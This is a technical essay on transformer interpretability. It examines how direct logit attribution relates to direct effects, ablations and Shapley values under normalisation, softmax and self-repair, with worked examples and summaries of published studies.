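Baroni and colleagues describe the 49% as DLA's error, which is fair if DLA is meant to estimate direct effects, as they assume. But DLA's contributions sum to the logit, unlike direct effects, so an "error" of 0% would mean giving up completeness in any model with a normalisation scale. In the A and B example, DLA correctly shows how the 0.6 was added up, yet the same measure gives an error of 40%, because the two methods differ by 0 for A and 0.4 for B, and the direct effects have a total size of 1.

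The 49% is a serious problem for anyone who reads a head's DLA as how much the logit would fall without that head. The two numbers can have opposite signs. Suppose component P writes (2, 4) and component Q writes (1, 0), which again gives the stream (3, 4). P's DLA is 0.4 and Q's is 0.2, so the logit is 0.6. Removing P raises the logit to 1, a direct effect of −0.4, while removing Q lowers it to about 0.447, a direct effect of 0.153.

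How often this happens in GPT-2 is unclear, because the 49% is an average over heads and tokens. A moderate disagreement everywhere or a large one in a few heads could produce the same figure. The interval is also wide, so the disagreement could be much smaller or larger.

Part of the 49% may be irrelevant to the model's predictions. Baroni and colleagues used the raw logit of the correct token, which can include a large amount that is common to all tokens and so has no effect after softmax. Adding (0, 10) to both output directions in the A and B example makes them (1, 10) and (0, 11) and leaves the probabilities unchanged for every possible stream. The first logit is now 43/5 = 8.6, and removing A raises it to 40/4 = 10. A's direct effect on this logit has changed from 0.6 to −1.4, while its DLA is still 0.6.

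This change does not affect the logit difference between the two tokens. A's DLA for the difference is 0.6 and its direct effect is 0.8, with or without the added vector. It would therefore be more informative to measure the disagreement on logit differences, or after subtracting the average logit.

It would not necessarily give a smaller figure. In the original example, the disagreement is 40% for the first logit, 20% for the second and 30% for their difference. The formula for direct effects implies that the disagreement is proportional to the logit difference that remains after the component is removed, so the change of scale hardly matters if two tokens are nearly tied without the component. Apart from bias terms, the sum alone determines which of two tokens scores higher, because the scale divides both logits by the same positive number.

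### Models with RMSNorm

The algebra is the same for RMSNorm, which many recent language models use, so the disagreement must occur there too, but no measurement comparable to the 49% seems to exist for a model that uses it. The available evidence concerns the sum, the signs of effects and the ranking of heads.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) checked the sum in two models. In Llama-3.1, the head contributions added up to 1.0008 times the quantity they were meant to reconstruct. In OLMo-3, they initially added up to 3.05 times that quantity. OLMo-3 normalises each attention and MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the first calculation left this out. Including the normalisation's scale factor brought the ratio to 0.9999.

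The episode is a good reason to check completeness, even though a correct calculation always passes. It also shows that an OLMo-3 head's contribution depends on two frozen scales. The other heads in its layer help determine the first scale, so removing one of them would change what this head adds to the residual stream, even though the heads run in parallel.

*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) studied logit contrasts in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2. One effect was positive in Qwen2.5 and negative in Llama-3.2. Freezing the final divisor changed neither sign, so a changing scale did not cause the opposite results. This supports the direction of those effects, but not the credit assigned to individual components.

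Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) used a similar approximation to rank heads in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They looked for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text that doesn't state it word for word. They scored each head by how far its output points towards the correct token, comparing what it reads from the relevant passage with what it reads elsewhere, and left out the final normalisation. They argue that RMSNorm acts almost like a common rescaling at each step, so omitting it doesn't change the ranking within a step.

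That is true with a frozen scale. The gradient also includes the deduction for each component's share of the stream's squared length, which can change the components' order. Gradient times input gives −0.128 for P and 0.128 for Q, the reverse of their order under DLA.

As a check, Gema and colleagues replaced their plain projection with a learned linear map for each layer. In Gemma-3-27B, the high-scoring heads were still mostly in the late layers, though two heads in layer 11 scored highly only with the learned map. Because this map corrects for later layers as well as normalisation, the check does not isolate the effect of the normalisation scale.

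An ablation test supports the ranking more directly. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0, while ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. The highest-scoring heads were evidently important, even though the scores were calculated without the normalisation.

Another way to avoid the problem is to train small models without normalisation. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) does this to study how the design of a transformer's MLP blocks affects its attention. When the researchers repeated the training with RMSNorm, the qualitative patterns persisted, but the differences between designs shrank. Qualitative findings from models without normalisation may therefore carry over to normalised models more reliably than effect sizes do.

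### Neurons that work through the scale

Some components affect the output mainly by changing the divisor, and DLA misses most of their effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied such neurons in the last MLP block. These neurons write long vectors in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. This adds little to any logit directly, but it lengthens the residual stream vector and so increases the divisor. The larger divisor shrinks all the logits and the differences between them, which makes the probabilities more even and the model less confident.

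A third component, C, can do the same in the A and B example. Suppose the stream has a third coordinate, in which both tokens' output directions are zero, and C writes (0, 0, 12). The stream becomes (3, 4, 12), which has length 13. The logit difference between the two tokens goes from −0.2 to about −0.077, and the first token's probability rises from 0.450 to 0.481. C's DLA is 0 for both logits, but its direct effect on their difference is about 0.123, all of which comes from the scale.

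Stolfo and colleagues found that, as expected, neurons that lower the model's confidence make its predictions worse when it is right and better when it is wrong. The 49% figure does not cover these neurons, because Baroni and colleagues compared DLA with direct effects only for attention heads. The two measures probably disagree much more for these neurons.

Models without LayerNorm offer a clean test of this mechanism because their divisor is fixed. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three leading confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm, and replaced their activations with averages. In the original model, this lowered the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither changed, even though the neurons still had large weights and still wrote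 in the ignored directions.

GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident without LayerNorm. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034. The original model's calibration error is published as 0.0019, which is probably a misprint for 0.019, since the 95% interval given is 0.018 to 0.020. In GPT-2 XL, the calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

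The disappearance of the confidence neurons' effect does not fully explain how removing LayerNorm changed the model. Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three of these neurons in a version of GPT-2 Small that had received the extra training but kept its LayerNorm. Its entropy then matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

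## Does softmax break the sum?

The output softmax does not break DLA's sum, because DLA decomposes the logits and softmax is applied after them. But people often want to explain a probability, which is not a sum of component contributions even if the normalisation scale is frozen. Nguyen (2026) notes in *IG-Lens* that DLA is additive for logits but not for probabilities. A transformer also applies softmax inside every attention head, which affects attempts to attribute the output to earlier components.

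### Four quantities to divide

Someone who wants to know why a model favoured a token can decompose the token's logit, its logit difference from another token, its log-probability or its probability.

| Quantity | Formula | Additive with a frozen scale? | Changes if every logit rises by 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | zᵢ | yes | yes |
| Logit difference | zᵢ − zₖ | yes | no |
| Log-probability | zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | no | no |
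| Probability | exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | no | no |

The log-probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every token. This shared term is not additive. Suppose two tokens have logits of 0, and two components each raise the first token's logit by 2. The shared term starts at 0.693, then rises by 1.434 when the first component is added and by 1.891 when the second is added.

In the last column of the table, a component adds 5 to every logit. DLA credits it with 5 for every token, but it changes no logit difference. It also changes no probability, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this fact to argue against explanations of single logits. Adding any one function of the input to every logit can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the training loss.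 The paper concludes that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) turns the argument into an attack on an image classifier. It adds the same term, which depends strongly on one corner of the network's last pooling layer, to every class score. The probabilities stay the same, and so does a heatmap computed from them, but a heatmap computed from the scores no longer correctly highlights a soccer ball. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that separate training runs could produce equivalent classifiers with very different scores, so the problem could arise without tampering.

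It is less clear how much this affects ordinary networks. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested attribution methods on image classifiers with a planted trigger, so the right explanation was known. Gradient-based methods gave noticeably different results for logits and probabilities, and located the trigger better when applied to logits. The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew.

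Of the four quantities, only the logit difference is both additive and unaffected by adding the same constant to every logit. Both properties also hold for any weighted sum of logits whose weights sum to 0, such as a logit minus the average logit.

But a logit difference also leaves out any effect that changes both logits equally. Suppose a model can choose between "Mary", "Bob" and "the", all with logits of 0, and an attention head then adds 2 to both names. Mary's logit rises by 2 and her probability rises from 0.333 to 0.468, an increase of 0.34 in log-probability. The logit difference between Mary and Bob stays at 0. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, consider a head of this kind and regard leaving out its effect as an advantage, because the head doesn't help the model pick the right name.

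That is right if the question is why the model chose "Mary" over "Bob", but not if the question is why it chose "Mary" at all. In the Colosseum example, some heads raised the scores of countries in general. They would get little credit for the difference between "Italy" and "Spain" but more for the difference between "Italy" and "Rome", so a logit difference is hard to interpret without knowing the comparison token.

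The difficulty disappears if a model has only two possible outputs, because the logit difference then determines both probabilities. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) comes close to this case. It applies DLA to the logit difference in 50 models that predict the rank of an elliptic curve, and compares curves of rank 0 with curves of rank 1. The second layer's MLP block contributed 3.2 times as much as the first layer's on average, and 7.5 times as much as a single attention head.

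### Probability depends on what is already there

Take two components that each add 2 to a logit difference between two tokens, starting from 0.

| | Neither | One | Both | First to arrive adds | Second adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Log-probability | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.018 | 0.566 | 0.109 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.381 | 0.101 |

The two components do the same thing, yet whichever is added first raises the probability almost four times as much as the other. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each component 0.241. These shares sum to 0.482, the full rise in probability. But removing either component from the full model lowers the probability by only 0.101.

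Shapley values therefore exist for probabilities, but passing each logit contribution through softmax doesn't produce them. A contribution of 2 on its own raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.881, so this method would give each component 0.381, for a total of 0.762, well above the actual rise. The additivity axiom doesn't help either, because it applies to sums of payoffs and a probability is not a sum of logits. Finding the Shapley values requires evaluating the probability for each set of components, or estimating the average by sampling.

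If a token has probability p, raising its logit by a small amount δ raises its log-probability by about (1 − p)δ and its probability by about p(1 − p)δ. A component that adds δ to the logit therefore changes the probability most when p is near 0.5 and hardly at all when p is near 0 or 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

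The rule also explains why log-probability seems like a good compromise. While p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so log-probability rises almost as fast as the logit. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, chose it partly because they wanted scores that add up approximately. They moved in 60 equal steps from the first layer's input to the final stream of Llama-7B and computed the correct token's probability at each step. The log-probability rose roughly linearly for the first 40 steps and then flattened, while the probability rose linearly only over the last 20. *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing the facts a language model has learned, uses the same score and also treats it as approximately additive.

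The approximation is rough. If the scores were additive, an MLP block's neuron scores would sum to the block's own score. In Yu and Ananiadou's results for Llama-7B, the neuron scores sum to 2.5 on questions about languages, while the block scores sum to 1.74. The corresponding figures are 5.1 and 4.30 for capital cities and 2.8 and 3.05 for months. The neuron totals are also small compared with the positive and negative scores that cancel to produce them. For languages, the positive neuron scores alone sum to 77.4.

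### Does the choice change which components look important?

Softmax does not break the sum in the simplest setting, which has one prompt, two candidate tokens and a frozen scale. The probability there rises whenever the logit difference rises. If one component contributes more to the difference than another, adding it to any set of the other components therefore adds at least as much probability, so its Shapley value can't be smaller.

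When effects are averaged over prompts, two heads can rank differently by probability than by logit difference. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit difference on each of two prompts, while another adds 1 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. The second head has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. Suppose also that the logit difference without these heads is 0 on the first prompt and 6 on the second. Added on its own, the first head raises the probability by 0.381 on the first prompt and 0.002 on the second, while the second head raises it by 0.231 and 0.002. The first head now has the higher average, because the probability on the second prompt is already close to 1 and neither head can raise it much.

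Yu and Ananiadou found a difference of this sort between the layers of a network. They scored each neuron by how much it changed the prediction when added to the stream at its own layer. The top neurons in Llama-7B were all in layers 23 to 31 when scored by the change in probability, but were spread over layers 17 to 31 when scored by the change in log-probability. Early in the network the correct token still has a low probability, so even a useful neuron can't change that probability by much. If all the neurons had been added to the same stream, the two measures would have ranked them identically, because log-probability rises whenever probability does.

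They then set the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons for each sentence to zero. In Llama-7B, the probability of the correct token fell from 21.5% to 9.2% when they chose neurons by log-probability and to 10.0% when they chose them by probability. In GPT-2 Large, it fell from 7.1% to 3.4% and 3.7%, respectively. Both measures evidently find important neurons, and the advantage of log-probability is small.

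The choice between logit difference and probability can matter more for negative components, which lower the correct answer's score. Zhang and Nanda used activation patching on GPT-2 Small, with 500 prompts of the "Mary" and "Bob" type. They altered each prompt so that the other name became the correct answer, then restored one head's original output at a time and measured how far the original answer recovered. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Two heads are known to lower the correct name's score. Logit difference detected both, but probability missed head 10 in layer 11.

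The probability metric missed one of the two heads because the original answer's average probability on the altered prompts was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The missed head scored −0.022, short of the −0.027 threshold for detection. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005. The probability metric then detected neither head, while logit difference still detected both.

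In a second experiment, they restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and compared the effect at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured in probability and 1.22 times as large when measured in logit difference. When they disrupted the subject with random noise instead of swapping in another landmark, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect in probability but the smaller effect in logit difference.

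These are total effects of patching, not shares of an output. But a Shapley value averages such effects, so it can miss the same ones if the payoff is a probability that is near 0 for most sets of components. Logit difference is the better default for dividing credit between components. Probability is the right payoff if the question is what made the model confident, as long as one accepts that a component's share depends on how confident the model already was.

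### The softmax inside attention

A head's attention weights come from a softmax over attention scores. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so a head can attend more to one token only by attending less to others. Every token the head can attend to affects every weight.

DLA uses the head's output from the ordinary run, so its final sum is exact. Softmax becomes a problem when we divide the head's credit among the earlier components that shaped its input. Some tracing methods hold the attention weights constant, which makes the credit easy to divide but leaves out how each component changed those weights.

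For example, suppose a head can attend to two positions. It would add 1 to a logit if it attended only to the first, and nothing if it attended only to the second. If the two attention scores are equal, each position has a weight of 0.5 and the head adds 0.5 to the logit. If an earlier component raises the first position's score by 2, without changing what the head moves from either position, the weight on the first position rises to 0.881 and the head adds 0.881 to the logit. If we freeze the attention weights, the earlier component gets no credit, although the head would add 0.381 less without that component.

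The omitted part can be most of a component's effect. In GPT-2 Small, the steering heads act on the queries of the name-copying heads. When Zhang and Nanda restored the steering heads' original activations on the altered prompts, the logit difference recovered completely (1.04, where 1 is the original value), and the copying heads' attention returned almost to its normal pattern. A method that freezes attention weights would assign the steering heads no credit for redirecting that attention.

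You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that passing credit through the attention softmax can make attributions worse. They compared two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed, treats attention weights as constants. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half of a head's credit to the attention weights and half to the vectors that the head moves. It then passes the attention weights' half back through the softmax with a linear approximation.

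The comparison used BERT-base, a 12-layer model, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The texts were single sentences from the SST dataset and full reviews from IMDB. You and colleagues computed each input token's leave-one-out score by masking the token and recording the change in the predicted logit. They also ran a removal test, in which they deleted tokens from most to least relevant and from least to most relevant, and measured how much the two orders differed in their effect on the prediction. A larger difference means that the ranking better separates relevant tokens from irrelevant ones.

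| Scores | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | The same, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP (weights frozen) | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP (credit passes through softmax) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Freezing the weights more than doubled the correlation on single sentences but barely changed it on full reviews. When You and colleagues froze the weights in only one layer at a time, the correlation on SST improved most around layers 6 and 10. AttnLRP was slightly ahead in the removal test on SST. Leave-one-out did worst in that test on both datasets, so the effects of removing tokens one at a time are evidently a poor guide to the effect of removing many.

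Changes of attention can still matter, and You et al. attribute their apparent unimportance to the approximation. If several attention scores are large and similar, the slope of the softmax hardly distinguishes the tokens, but removing one of them could change the output a great deal. A head that attends almost entirely to one token poses a similar problem. If that token's attention score is 6 higher than its only competitor's, its weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.002, but reducing the difference to 0 would cut the weight to 0.5.

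The two versions also differ outside the softmax, because CP-LRP gives all the credit to the moved vectors and AttnLRP gives them only half. Splitting products in half makes the credits depend on how the multiplications are grouped. You et al. illustrate this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the credits are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same either way, and setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. With zero as the baseline, the Shapley value gives each factor 8 regardless of the grouping.

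They tested the same effect in two small attention networks without softmax, trained on handwritten digits. The networks computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order, and their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. The gap between 0.52 and 0.22 on SST may therefore come partly from the halving rule. Even 0.52 is a modest correlation, so frozen weights are at best the less bad of the two options for predicting what happens when a token is masked.

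### Transformers are not additive in their input tokens

The attention softmax also limits which functions of its input a transformer can compute. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models* that a transformer cannot represent an additive model of its input tokens. Such a model gives each token a weight, which may depend on the token's position, and computes the log-odds between two classes (a logit difference) as the sum of these weights plus a constant.

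The proof uses texts that repeat one word. Take "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on, and leave out positional embeddings, the vectors that normally tell a model where each token stands. With k copies, every copy gets an attention weight of 1/k, and the head moves the same vector v from each. Its output is

k · (1/k) · v = v

whatever k is. The rest of the network receives the same input for every length, so it produces the same output. An additive model would have to change its output by the weight of each extra "perfect". With several layers, the argument repeats, because identical vectors at the start of a layer are still identical at the end. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend on the first token alone.

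Real models have positional embeddings, so the proof does not strictly cover them. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not feasibly use position to undo the softmax for every possible text. They support this with an experiment in which the labels followed an additive rule over ten words. A simple fully connected network learned the rule fairly well, but BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost constant outputs however many times "perfect" was repeated.

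The result requires texts of different lengths. If every text has the same number of tokens, a head in the proof's simplified transformer that attends equally to every token outputs the average of the token vectors, which is a sum with one term per token. The proof therefore applies most directly to methods that delete tokens or mask them from attention, and less to methods that replace one token with another.

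As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), which gives each token two numbers. The value v is the log-odds that the token would produce alone, and the importance s sets its weight when other tokens are present:

F = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

The output is thus a weighted average of the values. If a text consists of one word with a value of 2, adding an equally important word with a value of 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1.5, although both values are positive. In an additive model, adding a word with a positive value always raises the output.

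Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and tried to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than the best competing method's. In a test that used only the ranking of tokens, it did about as well as SHAP, with an average score of 0.032 for both. Its advantage is in predicting the size of changes, which is harder to do with one number per token. Shapley values for tokens still exist and sum correctly, but subtracting a token's share from the output doesn't reliably predict the output without that token.

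None of this contradicts the additive residual stream. The theorem compares a model's outputs on different texts and shows that they can't all be computed by adding up a fixed score for each token. The sum in the residual stream has one term per component and describes a single run. In the repeated-word example, it holds exactly for two copies of "perfect" and for ten. The head writes the same vector v in both runs, and splitting v by source token gives each copy half of it in the first run and a tenth in the second.

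## Do the contributions predict what happens when a component is removed?

The contributions often don't predict what happens when a component is removed. In GPT-2, the final normalisation alone made DLA differ from direct effects, and total effects also include the responses of later components. Two small games show how much these responses can make DLA, ablation and the Shapley value differ.

In the first game, the logit is 1 if at least one of two heads is present. Suppose the first head writes 1, and a later backup head writes 1 only if the first has written nothing. In the second game, a writer head adds 1 to the logit, and a later eraser head reads that output and writes −1. The logit is 1 if only the writer is present and 0 otherwise.

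| Head | DLA | Fall in the logit when ablated | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Writer | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Eraser | −1 | −1 | −1/2 |

All of these numbers are correct. The DLA column shows what each head wrote into the final stream in the ordinary run. The ablation column shows how far the logit would fall if that head were removed and the other head's output could change as a result. The Shapley column shows what a head adds on average when the heads are added in a random order.

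The first head and the writer get the same three numbers, although the first head produces the whole logit and none of the writer's output survives. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the other head in each pair. DLA is additive, so this is fairly easy if one already knows which heads belong together. The joint DLA is 0 for the writer and the eraser, and 1 for the first head and its backup.

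### A head whose output disappears

Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components free up space in the residual stream by clearing what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with only four layers. They measured how much of a vector b is present in a vector a with the projection ratio

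PR(a, b) = a·b / |b|²

The ratio is 1 if a contains all of b, 0 if it contains none, and −1 if it contains b's exact opposite. Here b was the output of L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0) and a was the residual stream at later points, measured on 300 random samples of the training text. The ratio stayed close to 1 through layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2. Their summed output had a median ratio of −0.907, which means they removed 90.7% of what L0H2 had written.

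Heads can write in opposite directions by coincidence. To rule this out, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that the six heads read and move. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to L0H2.

Under DLA, erasure shows up as large contributions of opposite sign. One experiment measured two DLA contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens, at every position in 30 samples of text. The first was L0H2's own contribution, and the second was that of the part of the six heads' output that came from reading L0H2. The two had a correlation of −0.702 and a fitted slope of −0.613, so the erasers cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. This is largely the erasure finding in another form, because if some heads write the negative of most of a vector, projecting that vector and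 the heads' output onto any output direction will tend to give opposite signs.

To make the four adversarial examples in the title, Janiak and colleagues picked four tokens whose output directions align with L0H2's output, and wrote a prompt for each that made the token a natural continuation. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which GELU-4L completes with "bottom". L0H2 had a high DLA in favour of "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its DLA hardly changed, while the DLA of other heads that had scored high on these prompts changed a great deal. Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 makes no direct contribution to these predictions and that its DLA is misleading.

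The head's credit accurately measures what the head wrote, because a head that favours "bottom" by the same amount on any text still adds that amount. But it is misleading as a sign that the head worked out the answer. Measuring contributions from the head's average output instead of from zero would bring its credit close to 0 on all four prompts, whether or not a later head erased what it wrote. So the four prompts show the importance of the baseline at least as much as the importance of erasure.

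This was one head in one small model, but a weaker form of erasure seems to be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the outputs of whole layers in seven families of open models, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or aligned. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show this pattern.

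If two adjacent layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one wrote. That is much less than the 90.7% for L0H2, but it happens on nearly every token. The models learn this pattern, which in OLMo 7B was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. A single layer's DLA in these models will therefore often include something that the next layer removes.

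### Later components that compensate

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. They expected each ablation to lower the logit by at least the layer's direct logit attribution (DLA), since later layers would also lose an input they might need. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

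The compensation came from two sources, which resemble the two games. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more once the earlier one was gone, as the backup does. Late MLP blocks, which normally push down the logit of the model's top token, also pushed it down less, as the eraser does when it has nothing to erase. The second source mattered more when the ablated layer was deeper, and accounted for almost all of the compensation when that layer was layer 23 of 32. For layer 23, a straight-line fit between its DLA and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

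This model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the whole explanation for why models learn to compensate, although earlier researchers had suspected it was the cause.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) traced some of the compensation in GPT-2 Small to one mechanism. When earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text, head 7 in layer 10 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which helps the model predict "war". This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. If an ablation stops earlier heads from predicting the repeated token, head 7 no longer lowers its logit, which looks like compensation for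 the ablation.

They measured how much this matters on the "Mary" and "Bob" task by ablating the three main name-copying heads. For each later head i, they recorded its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, xᵢ, and after it, yᵢ. Head i's share of the self-repair is

(yᵢ − xᵢ) / Σⱼ (yⱼ − xⱼ)

where j runs over all the later heads. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, which normally lower the correct name's score, had a combined share of 39%. Some other heads behaved like the backup in the first game, contributing little in the intact model and raising the correct name's score after the ablation. A single ablation can therefore set off both kinds of response, and its total effect doesn't show how much each kind contributed.

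These studies used narrow tasks, but Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, using up to a million tokens per model, in models from several families. They examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had the highest DLA. For many heads in the later layers, components after the head partly compensated for its ablation.

The repair was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for a single head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M with a substantial DLA showed no clear correlation between its DLA on a token and the effect of ablating it there.

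Some of the repair doesn't depend on later components. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number. This enlarges the logit from the other components, as when removing B raised the logit from 0.6 to 1.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm alone offsets about 30% of a head's DLA, averaged over many layers. They divided LayerNorm's effect on each token by the head's DLA there, which gives extreme ratios when the DLA is small. To limit these, they set ratios below 0% to 0% and ratios above 100% to 100%, which can change the average. If the true ratio were −50% on half of the tokens and 50% on the rest, the average would be 0%, but the capped average would be 25%. They present the figure as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. In places they also call it 30% of the self-repair, which is a different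 quantity. For the head with a DLA of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30% of the DLA is 0.15 and 30% of the self-repair is 0.09.

Neurons in the last MLP block accounted for some of the remaining self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most active of them offset at least 10% of one head's direct logit attribution in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons counteracted the head in the intact model and did so less after the ablation. Different neurons contributed to the repair on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

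### Is the repair there before the ablation?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components already respond to a component with a fixed strength in the intact model, and that ablating that component only makes the response visible.

A single ablation can't settle this. In McGrath and colleagues' example, y = x + f, the backup f switches on and outputs u whenever x differs from the input u. A different backup, which always outputs u − x, gives the same y when the model is intact and when x is set to 0. The results differ at values in between, such as x = u/2, where y is 1.5u with the first backup and u with the second.

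Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed components by degrees. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the verdict margin, the average logit of words for the right verdict minus that of words for the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of this margin. They set the activation of these core neurons to

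a(λ) = m − (λ/2)(a′ − a)

where a is the neuron's activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner statement and m is the average of the two. A dose of λ = 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the partner. At each dose, they measured the contribution of later components (neurons and single directions within heads or MLP blocks). To do this they gave the component the activation it had on the partner statement, with the core dosed there as well, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared.

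Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, a component's contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The core neurons could affect 81 of the components tested, and 68 of these had a slope γ reliably different from 0. Fifty-two of the 68 had a negative slope, so they supported the verdict more (or opposed it less) as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. The contributions of the other 16 rose and fell with the core's signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 1/2 and −1/2 with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. On the "Mary" and "Bob" task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

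An ordinary ablation also applies a dose on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose its size. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 0 is a dose of −2, which is further toward "false" than the neuron's activation on the false statement. If the two activations are nearly equal, setting the neuron to 0 can be a far larger dose. This variation in dose could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

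Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is compatible with the 30% estimate for LayerNorm because the two figures are fractions of different quantities. The interventions also differ, since removing a head shortens the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on another statement may not.

The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but weaker evidence for a general law of self-repair, because the study covers one main task and measures the answer at one position. The outputs of the tested components promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the line can't predict the effect of an ablation in that range.

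The claim that the opposition is already present in the intact model also needs qualifying, because a component there contributes own + γ, which can be 0 or positive even when γ is negative. For example, the backup that outputs u − x contributes nothing in the intact model, but it counts as a counterweight because its slope is negative. A counterweight is already sensitive to the earlier component in the intact model, but this sensitivity doesn't always appear as opposition.

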